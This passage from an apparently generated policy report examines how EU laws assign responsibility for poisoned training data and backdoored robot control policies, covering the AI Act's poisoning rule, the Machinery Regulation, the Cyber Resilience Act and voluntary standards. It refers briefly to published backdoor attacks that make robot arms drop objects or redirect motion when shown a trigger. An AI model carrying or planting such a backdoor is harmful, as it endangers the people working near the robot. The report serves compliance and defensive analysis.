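Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning). That would cover both a contributor's altered episode and a tampered base model like the one in INFUSE. The duty would fall on the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, and not on the contributor.

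But Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act's articles, including Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, a year after the AI Act was originally due to take full effect. Robots that count as medical devices stay under the AI Act, with the same 2028 date.

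Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk organisation, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them. It also expects the practical effect to depend on what the delegated acts contain, which brings its view closer to Ståhl and Romani's.

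Even after 2028, the rule may not cover an ordinary robot policy. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component (or the machine itself) and the product needs an assessment by an independent body.

Under the Omnibus, a component can qualify as a safety component in two ways. The first is that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, which excludes a policy that only puts bowls on plates. The second is that its failure endangers people or property, which could easily include a policy that controls a strong robot arm. But such a policy would still have to meet the condition about independent assessment, and the Machinery Regulation requires that assessment only for certain categories of machine. The relevant categories cover machine-learning systems that "ensure safety functions", such as a system that stops the arm when someone comes near.

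The poisoning rule therefore probably does not cover a policy that only picks things up and puts them down, although a backdoor in such a policy could hurt someone. The rule could apply if the firm also relied on the policy to keep the arm away from people.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a robot

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It places most duties on the manufacturer, which includes anyone who has a machine made and sells it under their own name. The firm is the manufacturer of its robot even though it bought the arm and downloaded the policy. It must assess the risks, meet a list of safety requirements, prepare technical documentation and sign a declaration that the robot complies.

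None of the safety requirements mentions poisoned training data, but several could apply to its effects.

| Requirement | How it relates to a backdoor |
|---|---|
| Nothing the machine holds may fall or be ejected | Covers the drop in DropVLA whatever caused it, if the falling object could hurt someone |
| The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties | Fits a visitor who shows the robot a trigger, but less clearly a contributor who altered the data months earlier |
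| Software and data critical to safety must have adequate protection against intentional corruption | Could cover the installed weights, but may not extend to the data behind them |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software | Helps show when someone installed a policy, not whether it has a backdoor |
| A "self-evolving" control system must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Would cover redirection attacks such as GoBA, if the policy counts as self-evolving |

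The second requirement depends on what a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Published attacks, including trials on physical robot arms, make it harder to argue that poisoned demonstrations were unforeseeable. But no case has yet been confirmed outside research, and the requirement applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks".

The meaning of "self-evolving" is even less certain. The term might cover any behaviour a machine learned from data, or only behaviour that keeps changing after sale. The Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour, which suggests continuing change. On that reading, a SmolVLA policy with fixed weights would not count as self-evolving, and the rule that best fits a redirected robot would not apply to it.

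The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" also helps determine who checks the robot. If a machine-learning system has self-evolving behaviour and ensures a safety function, an independent body must assess it. Manufacturers can assess most other machines themselves. If a firm used a learned backdoor detector as a safety device, the detector might need an independent assessment even though the policy it monitored would not.

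The Regulation sets results that the manufacturer must achieve but does not prescribe a test for hidden triggers. The firm could therefore rely on ordinary trials in which the sticker never appears, although its risk assessment might be inadequate if it left out the published attacks.

A warning in the manual would probably not be enough. Manufacturers must first eliminate or reduce hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then tell users about the remaining risks. If a separate gripper check could prevent a dangerous drop, a manufacturer could not simply warn customers that it trained the policy on strangers' data.

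Authorities would also have trouble finding the backdoor from the machine's documentation. They can request source code or programming logic when they need it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, and the policy's 450 million weights fit that definition poorly. Authorities can also request other information needed to demonstrate compliance, which might include the names of the training datasets if the firm recorded them.

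The Regulation excludes machinery, including robots, specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that fall under separate EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so a firm selling a home robot would first need to determine whether its product is one of these.

Manufacturers and trade unions disagree about whether the January 2027 date is realistic. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four industry associations (CECE, CECIMO, EGMF and FEM) asked for the cybersecurity requirements to start on 11 December 2027 instead, in line with the Cyber Resilience Act. They estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million per platform architecture and complained that the technical standards would not be ready until late 2026.

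They had also asked to delay independent assessment of machine-learning safety systems by at least 24 months, but dropped this request in March 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both delays. The July 2026 amendment did not change the Regulation's starting date.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source publishers

The firm's robot is also a product with digital elements under the Cyber Resilience Act. Most of the manufacturer's duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They include due diligence on third-party components, including free ones. This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring the firm to check a downloaded policy, but due diligence could range from reading the model card to testing for backdoors.

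The publisher of the base policy may have no such duties. Commission guidance from July 2026 generally places freely available open-source software outside the Act unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. A student who uploads a fine-tuned policy for others to use is therefore probably exempt.

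Sorena, which publishes compliance advice, explains that sponsorship does not automatically make a project commercial, but donations can if they work like a price, for instance when only donors receive updates. That advice draws partly on a March 2026 draft of the guidance, so the final guidance may differ.

The Act is harder to apply to companies that give policies away to support another business. NVIDIA, for example, publishes GR00T openly and sells chips that robots run on. Whether that makes the policy part of a commercial activity would depend on how NVIDIA supplies it. It is also unclear whether a file of weights alone is software, because the Act defines software in terms of computer code.

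Hubs have a stronger argument that they are exempt. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, hosting open-source software on a public repository does not by itself count as supplying it on the market. The Act also defines open-source "stewards" as organisations that give sustained support to projects intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties, such as adopting a cybersecurity policy and cooperating with authorities. Neither the hosting exemption nor the steward rules require a hub to review every demonstration that a stranger uploads.

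The guidance is not binding, although authorities are expected to consult it so that they interpret the law consistently (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule definitively on these questions (Thomas Murray, 2026).

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, including its rule on data poisoning. This presumption applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements, so a declaration that covers only encryption and software updates would not be evidence that anyone had checked the training data.

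### Guidance and industrial standards

More specific advice on poisoning exists, but it is voluntary. In March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It separates control over training data from control over the model, which is close to this report's distinction between data-only and training-control attackers. It also treats backdoor attacks as needing access both during training and when the model runs. The taxonomy gives developers common terms and describes possible defences, but it doesn't certify a policy as safe.

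In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on protecting AI data. They recommend that organisations track where data came from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and check data for malicious content before training. A fine-tuner could apply all three measures to community demonstrations, but only the content check could catch a demonstration that its contributor poisoned before signing it.

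The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, added requirements on cyber threats that could affect a robot's safety, such as unauthorised access. An attacker who poisons a policy does not need unauthorised access to the robot, because the firm installs the policy itself. The standard is written for robot manufacturers and the companies that integrate robots into workplaces, not for people who share demonstrations.

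### Who is responsible for the firm's robot

Which law applies depends partly on when the firm first sells the robot. The 2006 directive covers robots placed on the market before 20 January 2027, and dealers may keep selling compliant ones after that date. A robot the firm first supplies in February 2027 has to meet the new Regulation, but the AI-specific requirements for machinery may still be more than a year away.

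The table shows how the three EU laws divide responsibility in this case.

| Party | Main responsibility | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Probably none under these laws, though other civil or criminal law may apply to deliberate sabotage | Supplying the data as part of a commercial product |
| Publisher of the base policy | Usually none if the policy is free and non-commercial | Marketing it commercially, or selling it as a safety component |
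| Model hub | Probably none for hosting alone | Supplying its own commercial products |
| Maker of the arm | Safety of the arm as supplied, with documents and instructions for whoever completes the robot | Selling the finished robot under its own name |
| The firm | Safety and cybersecurity of the whole robot, including the fine-tuned policy | Very little, since it sells the robot under its own name |
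| Customer | Using the robot as instructed, plus any duties as an employer | Making a substantial modification |

The firm remains responsible after the sale. If it has reason to believe that the robot does not comply with the Machinery Regulation, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot, as appropriate. If the robot also presents a risk, the firm must inform the national authorities.

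The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A backdoor probably counts as a vulnerability. But the 24 hours would start only when the manufacturer became aware of an attack, and the manufacturer might notice only that a robot sometimes drops things.

A customer who fine-tunes the robot again may take on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation places these duties on anyone who makes a "substantial modification". A purely digital change can qualify if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the existing safety controls.

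If the firm advertises that customers can train the robot on new tasks, it has planned for fine-tuning, and a customer who fine-tunes within those limits probably does not become the manufacturer. If the firm sells the robot for one fixed task and a factory installs a different policy, the factory may have to take over the manufacturer's duties. This test is hard to apply to an undiscovered backdoor, because the new risk exists but no one knows that it calls for another safeguard.

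An importer or distributor counts as the manufacturer if it changes a machine in a way that might affect compliance, even if the change does not meet the stricter test for a substantial modification. A dealer could easily make such a change by loading a newly fine-tuned policy before delivery.

The rules for hobbyists are less consistent. A non-professional who substantially modifies their own robot for their own use does not become its manufacturer. But the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. Read literally, this definition could cover someone who prints an SO-101 arm at home, even though someone who bought a finished robot and retrained it would be exempt.
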